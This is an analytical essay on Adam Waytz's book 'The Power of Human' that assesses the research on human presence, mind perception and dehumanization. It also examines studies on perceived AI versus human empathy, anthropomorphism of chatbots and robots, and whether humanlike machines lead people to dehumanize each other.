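# Adam Waytz's "The Power of Human" and its argument about technology

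## The book, its author and its reception

*The Power of Human* is a popular book by the social psychologist Adam Waytz. W.W. Norton published it in the United States on June 25, 2019, and in paperback in 2020. Waytz argues that other people's presence gives life much of its value and meaning, that modern life makes this easy to overlook, and that people can organize work, technology and relationships in ways that make it apparent again.

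Norton recommends *The Power of Human* to "individuals and institutions alike", and the book is partly popular psychology and partly management advice. Its library record lists its subjects as interpersonal relations, social interaction and corporate culture, with no heading for technology. The book is short, at 248 numbered pages, 36 of them references. Waytz presented it to both general and management audiences. In November 2019 he gave a public evening talk in Winnetka, outside Chicago, which Family Action Network (2019) advertised under the book's title. A month later he appeared on The Insightful Leader, a management podcast from his own business school. In the episode, *How You Should Divvy Up Work Between People and Machines*, he explained one of the book's core ideas, that a workplace is happier when people and machines each do what they are best at.

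Waytz teaches at the Kellogg School of Management at Northwestern University. According to his curriculum vitae (2024), he took a doctorate in psychology at the University of Chicago in 2009, spent two years at Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow, joined Kellogg in 2011 and has held a chair in ethics there since 2020. *The Power of Human* is his only book, alongside some sixty journal articles. Most of those articles concern when people see a mind in something and what follows when they do or don't. He has studied this question with regard to pets, gods, patients, political opponents, robots and self-driving cars. General Motors paid for some of the work on machines through a grant of about $224,000 for research on "effective interaction with autonomous agents". The Society for Personality and Social Psychology has twice given Waytz and his co-authors its prize for theoretical innovation.

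### Mind perception and its failures

This research is about mind perception, the psychologists' term for judging that another being can think, plan and feel. Nobody observes another mind directly, so people always have to infer it, and they can perceive a mind where there is none or fail to recognize one that exists.

One error is to see a mind where there is none, or more of a mind than there is. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, above all a mind, to something that is not human, as when the owner of a stalling car pleads with it to start. Waytz worked with Nicholas Epley, his doctoral collaborator at Chicago, and the neuroscientist John Cacioppo to explain why people do this. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, describes their "three-factor theory". The first factor is knowledge. People know from experience what it is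 like to be human, and they use that knowledge as a starting point for guessing about anything whose workings they can't see. The other two factors are motives. People want company, so they are readier to see a companion in an object when they lack one. They also want to deal effectively with their surroundings, and treating a thing as if it had intentions can help them predict what it will do. A laptop that crashes at random is thus more likely to seem to have a temper than a reliable one.

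Dehumanization is the opposite error: treating or seeing a person as lacking full human qualities, above all a full mind. In a chapter on mind perception, Schroeder, a psychologist who has often written with Waytz, divides the mind into agency, the ability to act on the world in a meaningful way, and experience, the ability to feel pleasure, pain and more complicated emotions. Anyone who sees another person's agency or experience as weaker than their own dehumanizes that person to some degree. Schroeder points out that dehumanization in this sense is common and often fairly innocuous. This definition is much broader than the ordinary one, which brings massacres to mind, and readers who assume the ordinary sense will find many of Waytz's claims exaggerated.

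The wide definition covers two kinds of dehumanization. In active dehumanization, someone regards a person or group as less than human, as slaveholders did when they justified slavery. An everyday example is a man at a family dinner who calls immigrants animals and means it. Passive dehumanization is overlooking that other people think and feel, without believing that they are less than human. A customer does this when they take a coffee without looking up from their phone and don't notice that the barista has been on their feet for eight hours. If asked, the customer would readily agree that the barista has feelings, while the man at the dinner might not say the same of immigrants.

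Waytz has studied active dehumanization in seven studies with Nour Kteily, Emile Bruneau and Sarah Cotterill, which Kellogg Insight's *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others* describes. The researchers showed participants the "Ascent of Man", a row of five silhouettes running from a creature on all fours to an upright human, and asked them to place various groups along it. Participants who rated a group as less evolved were more likely to support retaliation against it. Passive dehumanization is harder to measure because it involves no hostile opinion that a questionnaire could detect. Waytz had discussed both kinds together before the book came out, when he and Schroeder wrote of dehumanization "by commission and omission" in *Overlooking others* (2015).

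If dehumanization is anthropomorphism in reverse, the same three factors ought to explain it. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction, explains how. People use what they know of themselves to infer that others have minds, and they do this less with those who seem very unlike them, such as people living on the street. A boss who holds all the power has little need to work out what a subordinate is thinking. The third factor, the wish for company, is weaker in someone with plenty of friends, who therefore has less reason to wonder about the minds of strangers. Waytz and Epley titled a 2012 paper "Social connection enables dehumanization". This is awkward for a book in praise of human connection, because it suggests that a society could be full of close friendships and still be callous.

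### Four trends, of which technology is one

Waytz argues that human presence, meaning the perceived involvement of a person, makes experiences feel significant, encourages people to behave well and moves them to act. Nobody has to be in the room, as long as one knows that a person is behind an object or an act. He also argues that people increasingly fail to notice one another's humanity and are worse off for it.

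In interviews, Waytz blames the decline on four trends: political polarization, social stratification, automation, and the spread of buyer-seller relations. According to Kirkus Reviews (2019), he traces the enmity that followed the 2016 American presidential election to a failure of "seeing human" in people who voted the other way. On stratification, which separates rich and poor, he cites polls since 1970 in which a shrinking number of respondents agree that people can be trusted.

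Automation removes occasions on which people would otherwise meet. Keywell and Waytz (2016), in *In an Automated World, Human Connections Can Still Thrive*, used the train from downtown Chicago to Evanston as an example. A commuter buys a card from a vending machine, touches it to a sensor and rides home without dealing with anyone. The passengers have no occasion to think about the transit workers, so the journey illustrates how passive dehumanization could spread without ill will.

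The fourth trend concerns how people treat each other when they do meet. A buyer needs to know what a seller charges and whether the goods are sound, while neighbors tend to know much more about each other. On the *Curious Minds* podcast, Waytz complained that people are treated as members of "a market economy" rather than of a community.

Technology is one cause among four, and the other three would continue even if companies stopped installing robots. Norton's publicity gives a different impression by putting technology first. Its description of the hardback opens with social media, through which people can follow a politician's platform or a friend's moods without picking up the phone, and its description of the 2020 paperback begins with "faceless technology controlling our lives". By contrast, a later podcast interview with Waytz, the Singularity Discussion Series' *Ethics & Minds in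 the Age of AI*, centers on the idea that demonizing technology hides the people who use it. In 2023 he and Moran Cerf argued in an article that anyone worried about humanity should fear humans more than AI. Readers who take *The Power of Human* for a polemic against machines have probably relied too much on the publisher's description.

The four trends are less clearly causes than the list suggests. On *Curious Minds*, Waytz reversed the order, saying that people are becoming less engaged with each other and that this "then manifests in things like income inequality, political polarization" and market thinking. If inequality makes people overlook each other, reducing it should help. But if disengagement comes first, people in a more equal society might still ignore one another, and the remedy has to start with everyday contact. Perhaps the most charitable reading is that each makes the other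 worse, but that is hard to show from trends that all moved over the same decades.

### From human presence to conflict

According to Norton's description, the book begins with the value of human presence, then applies the idea to work, to technology, and finally to intimacy and conflict.

In the part on work, Waytz advises employers to build jobs around two human strengths, which he calls sociability (the skill of understanding other people's emotions and points of view) and variability (the capacity to handle change, variety and exceptions). He advises employees to keep their identity separate from their occupation. This seems slightly at odds with his recommendation on *Curious Minds* that people find more meaning in their jobs by thinking about how their work affects others, but the two can be reconciled. A nurse can take satisfaction in a patient's recovery without basing her whole worth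 on being a nurse, and she then has less to lose if a machine later takes over part of her job.

Waytz moves from work to partnerships between people and machines, in which each side does the tasks that suit it, and then to personal relationships. He promises to humanize both intimacy and conflict in what Norton calls "unexpected ways", and so improve relations with friends and enemies.

Waytz advises the more powerful side in a conflict to listen and the less powerful side to say how it has been hurt. Telling both sides to see the other's point of view would give them the same task, even though the weaker side has often already had to study the stronger one closely.

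A doubt about empathy runs through all this. Kirkus Reviews quotes Waytz's remark that empathy is "cognitively demanding", because imagining what goes on in another mind uses working memory, the small store of information a person can hold and process at one time. The strain is worst in jobs such as teaching, emergency response and customer service, which involve a lot of emotional labor, the work of managing one's own and other people's feelings. If that is right, telling people to empathize more will not achieve much. This would help explain why so much of the book's advice is about arrangements, such as who does which task and who speaks first in a dispute, and comparatively little of it urges people to try harder.

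### Reviews and endorsements

The book got few reviews. The two that appear repeatedly in library catalogues and Norton's publicity come from trade magazines that help librarians and booksellers decide what to buy. Any reviews in newspapers or academic journals are hard to find. Norton's page for the paperback, which came out more than a year after the hardcover, quotes no newspaper or journal.

Kirkus published the more critical review, in its issue of May 1, 2019. The reviewer called the book an interesting foray into emotional intelligence, "with good questions raised if not always entirely answered". The one specific complaint is that Waytz links the fall in trust since 1970 to income inequality, "but not as closely as one might wish". This objection is fair and fairly serious, because much else changed in America over those fifty years and stratification is one of the four trends Waytz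 uses to support his diagnosis. The reviewer says almost nothing about machines and dwells on partisan hatred, pornography, and drone pilots who called the children they had bombed "fun-sized terrorists", so someone who read only this review would hardly guess that the book discusses automation.

Library Journal's reviewer (2019) was favorable, noting the "copious amounts of scientific, psychological, and corporate research" and finding "knowledgeable insights and solutions" for an often cold world. Most of this short notice is summary, and it raises no objections. Neither magazine examined the experiments behind the claims. That is normal for reviews of a few hundred words at most, but it makes the book's reception a poor guide to whether its science is sound.

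The praise on the jacket comes from Adam Grant, Jonah Berger, Carol Dweck and Robert Cialdini, all well-known writers on psychology or business, and from Brad Keywell, chief executive of the company Uptake. Grant called the book "a road map for restoring dignity and compassion", and Cialdini wrote that Waytz had argued the case more compellingly than anyone he had seen. Publishers solicit such endorsements before publication to help sell a book, and NetGalley (2019), a site that offers early copies to reviewers, printed those of Grant, Berger and Dweck under the heading "Advance Praise". Norton's site lists endorsements under "Reviews", and on the paperback's page they appear next to lines from Library Journal and Kirkus. The Kirkus sentence is cut there after "emotional intelligence", leaving out the reservation about unanswered questions that follows. Keywell's praise should be given even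 less weight than the rest, because he co-wrote the article about the Chicago train.

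## Why human presence matters

The book's first claim is that human presence gives experiences significance, encourages moral behavior and moves people to act. Norton adds that it does so "more than any other psychological stimulus". The research behind the book compares people with objects, machines or nobody at all, so it can't show whether human presence has a greater effect than other stimuli, such as money or fear.

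Most of the relevant experiments concern significance, such as how much something hurts, how good it tastes, or what it is worth. There is less evidence on moral behavior, and most of it is indirect. Waytz's work with Kteily links denying people's humanity to harshness but doesn't show that a person's presence makes anyone kinder.

The claim also combines two ideas that need separate tests, that contact with people does good and that merely believing a person is involved adds value. Suppose a patient receives a kind note before an operation. The note may help because it comes from a friend who will visit the next day. But if a note written by the hospital's software and signed with an invented name would help just as much, then the benefit comes only from believing that a person wrote it.

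### Touch and pain

Waytz draws on research about touch and pain to support the value of contact. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist Sarah Master and colleagues applied heat to 25 women who had been with their boyfriends for more than six months. According to *The Social Modulation of Pain*, a systematic review, the women found the pain less unpleasant while holding their boyfriend's hand than while holding a stranger's hand or an object. Distraction does not seem to explain this, because the women responded to random beeps equally fast in every condition.

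In *Soothing the Threatened Brain*, the neuroscientist James Coan and colleagues scanned the brains of 16 happily married women who faced a possible electric shock. Threat-related brain activity was highest when a woman was alone. Holding a stranger's hand reduced it somewhat, and holding her husband's hand reduced it more, especially in the best marriages. *Communal Coping in Couples With Health Problems* reports a later replication that extended the result to friends and dating partners.

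These experiments were small, and they may exaggerate the advantage of a partner because holding a stranger's hand in a laboratory is odd and perhaps unpleasant. Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in a meta-analysis of the health benefits of touch, pooled 137 studies that compared touch, usually massage for adults, with no touch. Touch reduced adults' pain by 0.69 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But adults benefited about equally from the touch of someone they knew and that of a health professional (0.51 against 0.50). Familiarity may have made no difference because people expect a nurse or a masseur to touch them.

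The same meta-analysis compared human touch with touch by objects and robots. The physical health benefits were about equal, with effect sizes of 0.51 for people and 0.56 for objects and robots. For mental health, human touch had the larger effect, 0.58 against 0.34. This fits Waytz's argument, which is about meaning rather than physical health. But participants can't be kept from knowing whether a person or a machine is touching them, so the extra benefit might come from human skin or from knowing that it is human. Packheiser and colleagues also found signs that small studies had inflated the results.

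Contact may not be necessary, since Master's group found that a photograph of the absent boyfriend also dulled the pain, as Scientific American's *When Photos Are Painkillers* recounts. But a photograph can't squeeze back or notice suffering, and a partner's understanding may add to the relief. *Brain-to-brain coupling during handholding is associated with pain reduction* (2018) reported greater pain relief when the two people's brain activity was more closely coupled, and stronger coupling when the observer judged the other's pain more accurately. These are correlations, and couples who are closer to begin with might score higher on all three measures.

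Researchers studying whether human presence moves people to act have also looked at touch. *Tactile communication, cooperation, and performance* (2010) counted how often professional basketball players touched each other during the 2008–2009 season. Players and teams that touched more early in the season performed better later. Because the researchers only observed the players, friendly, cohesive teams may simply have touched more and also played better. In *A friendly pat on the back can improve performance in basketball*, Jacobs (2024) reports a follow-up study of free throws from the University of Basel, in which a pat also seemed to help.

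### Do relationships prolong life?

Norton's most striking claim about contact is that the survival rate of people with stronger relationships "has been found to be twice as high" as that of people with weak ones. The likely source is *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk*, a 2010 meta-analysis by Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton. It combined 148 studies with a total of 308,849 participants, whose average age was about 64 at the start. Each study measured participants' relationships and then tracked deaths, for an average of seven and a half years.

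The odds of survival were 1.5 times as high for people with stronger relationships (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.59). Odds are the number of people who survive divided by the number who die, so this does not mean that the survival rate was 1.5 times as high. In a group of 100 people, half with strong relationships and half with weak ones, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean that when 50 people have died, about 55 percent of the well-connected half is alive, against 45 percent of the other half. The well-connected half then has five more survivors, and its survival rate is a little over a fifth higher.

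"Twice as high" probably comes from a different figure in the paper. In studies with complex measures of social integration, which combined several kinds of information about a person's ties, the odds ratio was 1.91. Even that ratio gives survival rates of only about 58 and 42 percent in the same example. Norton appears to have chosen the largest result, rounded it up and then treated odds as a rate. The last mistake is easy to make because the paper describes its main result as "a 50% increased likelihood of survival".

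At the other end of the range, people who lived with someone had only 1.19 times the odds of survival of people who lived alone, and the confidence interval (0.99 to 1.44) includes no difference. This is a problem for a claim about presence, since people who live together are usually around each other a lot. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues point out that living alone is a poor measure of isolation, because someone who lives alone may have plenty of friends. That is reasonable, but it implies that the benefit comes from a network of relationships, which is more than having people around.

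Studies that only observe people can't settle whether a lonely person would live longer if they made friends. Someone who is already ill may stop going out and lose touch with friends, so that poor health causes isolation. Or something else, such as money or an easygoing temperament, may bring both friends and good health. The researchers can answer the worry about illness fairly well, because most of the studies followed ordinary members of the community, and the association between social ties and survival was about as strong whatever people's health at the start. Other causes are harder to rule out, because the studies controlled for different things, some controlled for nothing, and for measures such as network size the association was weaker in analyses with controls.

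An experiment would get around these problems, but no one can randomly assign people to marriage or isolation. The same is true of smoking, yet doctors are sure that smoking kills because many other kinds of evidence support that conclusion. Researchers can assign people to receive social support, but such trials have had mixed results. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues suggest that this is because the support mostly came from strangers, while the observational studies measured people's relationships with their own friends and families. They may well be right, but that would make the lesson narrower than the book's title, because the benefit would come from particular relationships and a kind stranger might provide little of it. Friends might also prolong life in ordinary ways, such as by urging someone to see a doctor and driving them there.

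### What buyers see in handmade goods

The other idea, that believing a person is involved adds value, is easier to test because experimenters can change what people believe and keep everything else the same. The psychologist Kurt Gray did this in three experiments in *The Power of Good Intentions*, and found that electric shocks hurt less, massages feel better and candy tastes sweeter when people think someone meant well. In the candy experiment, some participants heard that another person had picked the candy for them, and others heard that the choice was random.

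Shoppers respond to similar beliefs. *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), a press release from the American Marketing Association, describes research by Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer on what they call the handmade effect. Participants imagined buying a gift for someone close to them, and saw mugs, soap, leather goods and stationery described as machine-made, then pictures of handmade equivalents. They clearly preferred the handmade versions, and many would pay up to 17 percent more for them.

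The researchers' explanation is that buyers sense the maker's love in a handmade object, even when they have no idea who made it. Some of the handmade items carried hearts or the words "made with love", which would have suggested the idea to buyers. The better evidence is that people were keener to buy handmade gifts for loved ones, but not for more distant acquaintances. They also paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the best-performing product. If they had only thought that handmade goods were better made, the recipient shouldn't have mattered.

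Waytz attributes the appeal of handmade goods to people's habit of equating human effort with value. He makes this argument in a passage of the book that Kellogg Insight published in July 2019 as "The Appeal of Handmade in an Era of Automation". *On aesthetics and craftsmanship* (2024), a company's blog post that lists studies from the book, mentions a 2004 experiment in which people valued poems, paintings and medieval armor more when they believed the makers had worked harder on them.

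Love and effort often go together, but not always. A grandmother might knit a scarf in an evening, while a bored worker spends a week on a similar one. If people value effort, they should prefer the worker's scarf. Fuchs and colleagues controlled for perceived effort, along with quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride, and love still explained an important part of the preference. Effort is also awkward as evidence for human presence, because it needn't be human. The blog post describes another study from the book, in which people preferred websites that displayed signs of effort to websites that delivered identical results at once, even though no person was doing the work.

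Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) offer another possible explanation in *The mind in the object*. They argue that people value art and fine crafts because the maker has expressed themselves in a physical object. Fuchs later studied a preference for uniqueness with Armin Granulo and Stefano Puntoni, in research that Knowledge at Wharton describes. When glasses were the same price, participants preferred machine-made lenses but overwhelmingly chose frames made by people, because they wanted unusual frames. They also preferred a human tattooist to a robot, even though the researchers had told them the results would be identical. They minded a robot much less for removing a tattoo.

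Uniqueness is the explanation that poses the most serious problem for Waytz's argument, since a machine could make every pair of frames different. The tattoo result helps his argument, because people who still want a human tattooist when the two tattoos would look identical must care about something other than how the tattoo looks.

### The same words from a person or a machine

Language models now allow a much harder test, because they can write the kind of message that people used to get only from each other. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing a reply. An AI wrote all the replies. Participants who thought a person had written to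 them rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations more empathic. This difference is modest. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who believed a person wrote the reply would give the higher rating about 60 percent of the time.

The result held across language models, reply lengths and waiting times. It was strongest for replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that when people could choose, they chose a human for emotional engagement, and some would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

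Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the first study with a newer model and 272 participants. Her *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (2025) found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations between the two groups. Both groups, including the one that knew an AI had written the replies, rated them above 8 out of 10 on average. The gap was small and not statistically significant for whether the reply showed understanding, but larger for whether the writer shared the participant's feelings and cared. People seem fairly willing to believe that an AI has understood them, but much less willing to believe that it cares what happens to them.

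Similar labels make people value creative work less. The blog post on craftsmanship mentions a brain-imaging study by Ulrich Kirk in which people liked the same artworks less when they were labeled as computer-generated. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* connects today's "AI disclosure penalty", the drop in appreciation when people learn that AI made something, with the long-standing premium for handmade goods.

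One could conclude that all this is prejudice, since the words were the same and, in the empathy experiments, no human had written any of them. Believing that a person had written them was enough to make participants feel more supported. This is an uncomfortable result for a book that recommends real human contact. A company could get the same benefit by lying about who wrote the words, and it has a reason to. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard warns, based on the study, that openness about AI may reduce engagement and quality scores.

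But a false belief can be about something valuable. Someone who treasures a forged letter from a friend is mistaken about the letter, but it is still sensible to want a real one. A reply from a person, unlike the same words from a machine, is evidence that somebody spent a few minutes thinking about one's trouble, and perhaps that they would do so again. On this view, a true human label is informative, and people are right to use it. This seems the better reading of the empathy results, but the experiments can't prove it. They measured how people felt about a reply just after reading it, not whether the human label did them lasting good.

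Whether the preference will fade depends on its cause. If people rate AI lower because they expect clumsy replies, better models should close the gap. Zhao instead found a larger gap with a newer model, but the study was small and its participants were much older than the original ones. The gap should last longer if it comes from a belief that AI doesn't care about them, because better prose won't change that belief. Puntoni expects the taste for human work to last, and perhaps to grow as machines do more.

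It could also disappear for reasons that have little to do with what people value. In the original studies, participants found a supposedly human reply less empathic if they suspected that AI had helped with it. Zhao found no clear effect of this kind, and wonders whether people have begun to accept such help. But Anat Perry, one of the original researchers, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI writes all of them. People might then want human sympathy as much as ever but get less comfort from it, because they could no longer tell when they had received it.

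## Whether humanizing machines leads people to dehumanize each other

Technology might make people overlook each other in two ways. Machines can take the place of other people, which leaves fewer occasions to notice that anyone else thinks and feels. They can also come to seem human themselves, so that being human looks less special. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Technology replaces encounters with other people.
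2. With fewer encounters, people overlook other minds more easily.
3. People readily see minds in machines.
4. When machines seem more human, people seem less so.

Waytz argues that technology is replacing encounters between people and that this does harm. The summary of his Curious Minds interview gives the example of apps that let people find a restaurant or keep up with friends without talking to anyone. One theme of his academic work is that people see minds in machines, but the idea that humanizing machines leads people to dehumanize each other comes from elsewhere. Sherry Turkle, a media scholar, wrote in *Alone Together* that people seem set on treating objects as human and "content to treat each other as things". Waytz and Gray (2018) quote her in *Does Online Technology Make Us More or Less Sociable* as an example of a "starkly pessimistic" view. The main experiments supporting this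 view are by other researchers.

The book's complaint about automation does not depend on Turkle's idea. Even if humanlike machines did not lower people's opinion of each other, a Chicago commuter who never meets a transit worker would still have little reason to think about transit workers.

### Fewer encounters, less understanding?

Waytz and Gray reviewed how the internet, mobile apps and virtual reality affect sociability. In existing data from 62 countries, people reported less empathy where more of the population used the internet, a moderate correlation of −0.31. But internet use no longer predicted empathy once Waytz and Gray controlled for each country's individualism. In a 2002 American survey, people who spent more time on email were slightly less empathic, but the correlation was only −0.07, which means email time accounted for about half a percent of the variation in empathy.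 Waytz and Gray called these results inconclusive.

They then argued that the effect depends on what online contact adds or displaces. Online contact should help when it supplements close friendships. This fits a study of 942 Dutch adolescents, in which those who used social media more became better at understanding and sharing other people's feelings. It should also help people who find face-to-face contact hard, and several small studies have used virtual reality to train autistic people to read emotions. Online contact should do harm when it draws people out of close relationships and into shallow ones. In one experiment, 51 students spent five days at a camp without phones, computers or television, and improved more at recognizing emotions than a similar group who kept their devices. The improvement may have had another cause, such as the students spending all day together.

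This is much weaker than the claim that technology replaces encounters. Waytz and Gray even point out that time online doesn't necessarily replace time with other people, because some research finds that adolescents who use the internet more also take part in more sports and clubs. Their emphasis on close relationships also fits badly with the train example. Buying a ticket from a clerk is a very shallow encounter, so replacing the clerk with a machine should barely affect the commuter's sociability. Waytz could reply that the commuter instead loses a reminder that people run the trains. That is plausible, but the review covers research on empathy and similar skills, and someone can be good at reading faces and still forget that the transit workers exist.

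The review also concerns technology through which people deal with each other, whereas a ticket machine replaces a person. Gray, Yam and colleagues, including Waytz, try to extend the argument to such machines in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 chapter in *The Handbook of Social Psychology*. In the accepted manuscript, they reason that if dealing with people through machines "may decrease sociability", dealing with machines instead of people "will affect our social abilities even more potently". They support the first claim only with the 2018 review, and they cite no experiment for the step from "may" to "will".

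The chapter describes one case in which a machine directly replaces a person. At a large Japanese temple, a robot called Mindar gives sermons. In a preliminary study there, most visitors liked Mindar, but they donated less than visitors who saw a human priest preach. This is what Waytz would expect if human presence encourages people to behave well. But visitors may also have found a robot's sermon less convincing, or thought that a temple with a robot didn't need their money.

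Even where technology reduces encounters, other minds may not become easier to overlook. Waytz and Epley found in 2012 that feeling socially connected can make people readier to dehumanize outsiders. If so, the effect of technology depends heavily on which encounters it removes. The worst technology would keep friends in constant touch and remove dealings with everybody else, as when a commuter buys her ticket from a machine and texts a friend all the way home. The narrower premise that people need contact with those outside their own circle therefore seems more defensible than a general claim about encounters.

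### Minds in machines

There is much better evidence that people readily see minds in machines. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, often by turning the user's words into a question. Gray and colleagues recount that it convinced many users they were talking to a human and made them feel more understood.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's three-factor theory, published in 2007, attributes such reactions to what people know about themselves, their wish for company and their need to predict how things will behave. All three applied to ELIZA. It used language, which its users had only ever exchanged with other people. It seemed to listen, and they couldn't see how it worked.

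The theory also implies that the same machine will seem more human to some people than to others. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested this in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* with 183 people recruited online. They randomly assigned each person either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The more participants wanted company, support or someone to talk to at the start, the more of a mind they attributed to Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but their loneliness was almost unrelated to how much of a mind they attributed to it (0.03).

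Wanting company predicts anthropomorphism better than lacking it, a useful correction to earlier research that had linked humanizing machines to loneliness. The finding makes sense because people who have been lonely for a long time may come to distrust others and stop looking for company. Some participants attributed mental states to the word games.

Designers can exploit this tendency. In 2014 Waytz, Heafner and Epley used a driving simulator to test how people respond to an autonomous car with a name, a gender and a voice. According to Waytz's slides for a talk, *Humans and Machines*, people trusted such a car more and blamed it less for an accident. He lists this finding among the remedies for distrust of technology, along with the finding that people trust a robot more with social work, such as therapy, if its face looks emotional.

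There are good reasons to want such a remedy. The same slides cite research in which people bet on human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better, and someone who feels that way about cars may refuse a safer one. But a name doesn't make a car safer, so the extra trust is justified only if people trusted the car too little before. The drop in blame is more worrying, because passengers who forgive "her" for a crash may forget to ask what the company that built the car did wrong. That would be an odd result for Waytz, who wants people to notice the humans behind machines. If humanizing machines also lowers people's opinion of each other, the remedy has another drawback.

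### Do humanlike machines make people seem less human?

The most direct evidence that humanizing machines leads people to dehumanize each other comes from *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024), which reports five main experiments with about 1,900 people in all. Kim and McGill explain the effect by assimilation, in which people judge two things as more alike when they put them in the same category. After thinking about a politician caught in a scandal, for example, people trust politicians in general less. In their account, a machine that seems to have feelings starts to seem human. But people still think it has less of a mind than a person does, so grouping it with humans lowers their view of humans.

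In the first experiment, 195 participants watched a video of the robot Atlas dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it. All participants then considered three proposals: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and making warehouse staff wear wristbands that track their every movement. Support was low in both groups, but higher among those who had seen the robot dance (3.04 against 2.64 on a seven-point scale).

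Two other experiments involved real choices. In one, 280 people read either that AI had become astonishingly good at responding to emotions or that it couldn't really feel them. They then rated an average person on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a fully developed human. The first group gave a rating of 78 and the second gave 83. Next, everyone read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose either an Amazon or a Costco gift card to receive if they won a draw. In the first group, 65 percent chose Amazon's card, compared with 52 percent in the second.

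In the other experiment, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service. Of those who read that it adapted to customers' emotional needs, 37 percent gave up a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of human customer service staff, compared with 50 percent of those who read that it summarized customers' information.

Only some kinds of machine had this effect. Participants who read about an AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions dehumanized people more than those who read about a program that summarized surveys (3.12 against 2.86 on a seven-point scale). Reading about a brilliant diagnostic program made no significant difference (2.92). In another experiment, Kim and McGill showed the Atlas videos again but told half the participants that the robot also had infrared and X-ray vision. The effect reversed in this group, and those who saw the robot dance dehumanized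 people less than those who saw it do parkour. Apparently, the robot's alien powers reminded them how different humans are.

The effect is probably real, because Kim and McGill registered their plans in advance and found it with several kinds of machine. But it is small, and participants still clearly distinguished people from machines. In the gift card experiment, the article about emotional AI raised ratings of AI by 14 points, to 41, and lowered ratings of people by only 6. Kim and McGill propose that seeing machines as more human makes people seem less human, which leads to worse treatment of people. This process also seems to account for less than a tenth of the differences in gift cards and donations.

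Other explanations could account for some of the rest. The article about AI's limits praised humans' "intrinsic human empathy", which may have raised that group's opinion of people while the other group's stayed the same. And participants who had read that a machine was looking after upset customers may have thought the staff needed less help. The experiment with the AI therapist is less open to such objections, because it compared the therapist with a dull survey program, but it measured only what people said about others.

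The reversal makes it hard to predict the effect outside the laboratory. A modern chatbot can console someone and then summarize a long report in seconds, so it is both emotionally humanlike and clearly unlike a person. The experiments don't show which trait would matter more, or whether the effect lasts beyond the few minutes in which Kim and McGill measured it.

LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) reports the researchers' advice that companies stress how AI differs from humans and remind customers when they are dealing with a real person. Giving a car a name and a voice does nearly the opposite. Kim and McGill found no such effect when an ordinary product without AI looked humanlike, but an AI agent with a humanlike appearance reduced donations to charity. An autonomous car is more like that agent than like an ordinary product.

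*Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* describes four studies in which people more inclined to anthropomorphize were also more inclined to dehumanize others and to support dehumanizing policies. The three-factor theory gives a reason to expect the opposite. If people see minds because they want company, those quickest to see minds in chatbots should also be quickest to see them in strangers. Much of the evidence from the four studies is correlational, so a third trait may explain both tendencies, but the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that some people see more minds everywhere.

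Longer studies of chatbots are more reassuring, although they measured other things. After three weeks, Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between Replika users and word-game players in loneliness, social health or the effect they reported on their relationships. The Replika users wanted company more after one week and after two, but not at the end. Those who saw more of a mind in Replika said it had done their relationships more good, and by the last day the correlation was very strong (0.71). Yet they scored no better on a separate scale of social health. They may have benefited in ways the scale didn't measure, or they may have liked Replika and praised it in every respect. The researchers randomly assigned people to use the chatbot, but couldn't control how human it seemed to them.

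Four weeks later, 22 percent of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using Replika, while 62 percent of the other group had kept playing word games. A chatbot that most people drop after a study is unlikely to replace their friends, though people who seek out a companion themselves may be more attached to it. A larger experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had 981 people talk to a chatbot for four weeks, by text or voice and on different kinds of topic. Neither the medium nor the topic significantly affected loneliness or time spent with other people. Guingrich and Graziano point out that everyone in that experiment used a chatbot, so it can't show how they would have fared without one. Neither study measured whether participants came to see other people as less human.

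### Robots as rivals

Automation might also change how people treat each other by threatening their jobs. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz reported in 2020 that people who worry about automation tend to be more hostile to immigration. This hostility is open, unlike the passive dehumanization on the train. Gray and colleagues suggest that exposure to automation makes immigrants seem like a similar threat to people's jobs, wages and values.

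In the same year, Jackson, Castelo and Gray argued for the opposite effect, that seeing robots as a separate group may make people notice how much humans have in common. They found that people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about human outgroups, and that reminding people of the robot workforce reduced their prejudice. In an economic simulation, the presence of robots also reduced racial discrimination in wages. Kim and McGill's robot with X-ray vision may have worked in a similar way, since it was clearly not human and made people seem more human.

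The two results conflict, because worry about robots was associated with more hostility in one case and less in the other. Perhaps the kind of group explains the difference. Someone who fears for their job may see robots and immigrants as competitors for the same work, but has no such reason to resent a colleague of another religion. If so, automation would reduce some prejudices and increase others. This is only a guess, and Gray, Waytz and their colleagues don't choose between the two findings in their handbook chapter. They also raise a third possibility, that people will get used to robots and little will change. The composer John Philip Sousa's 1906 warning that recorded music would ruin American music, for example, proved wrong.

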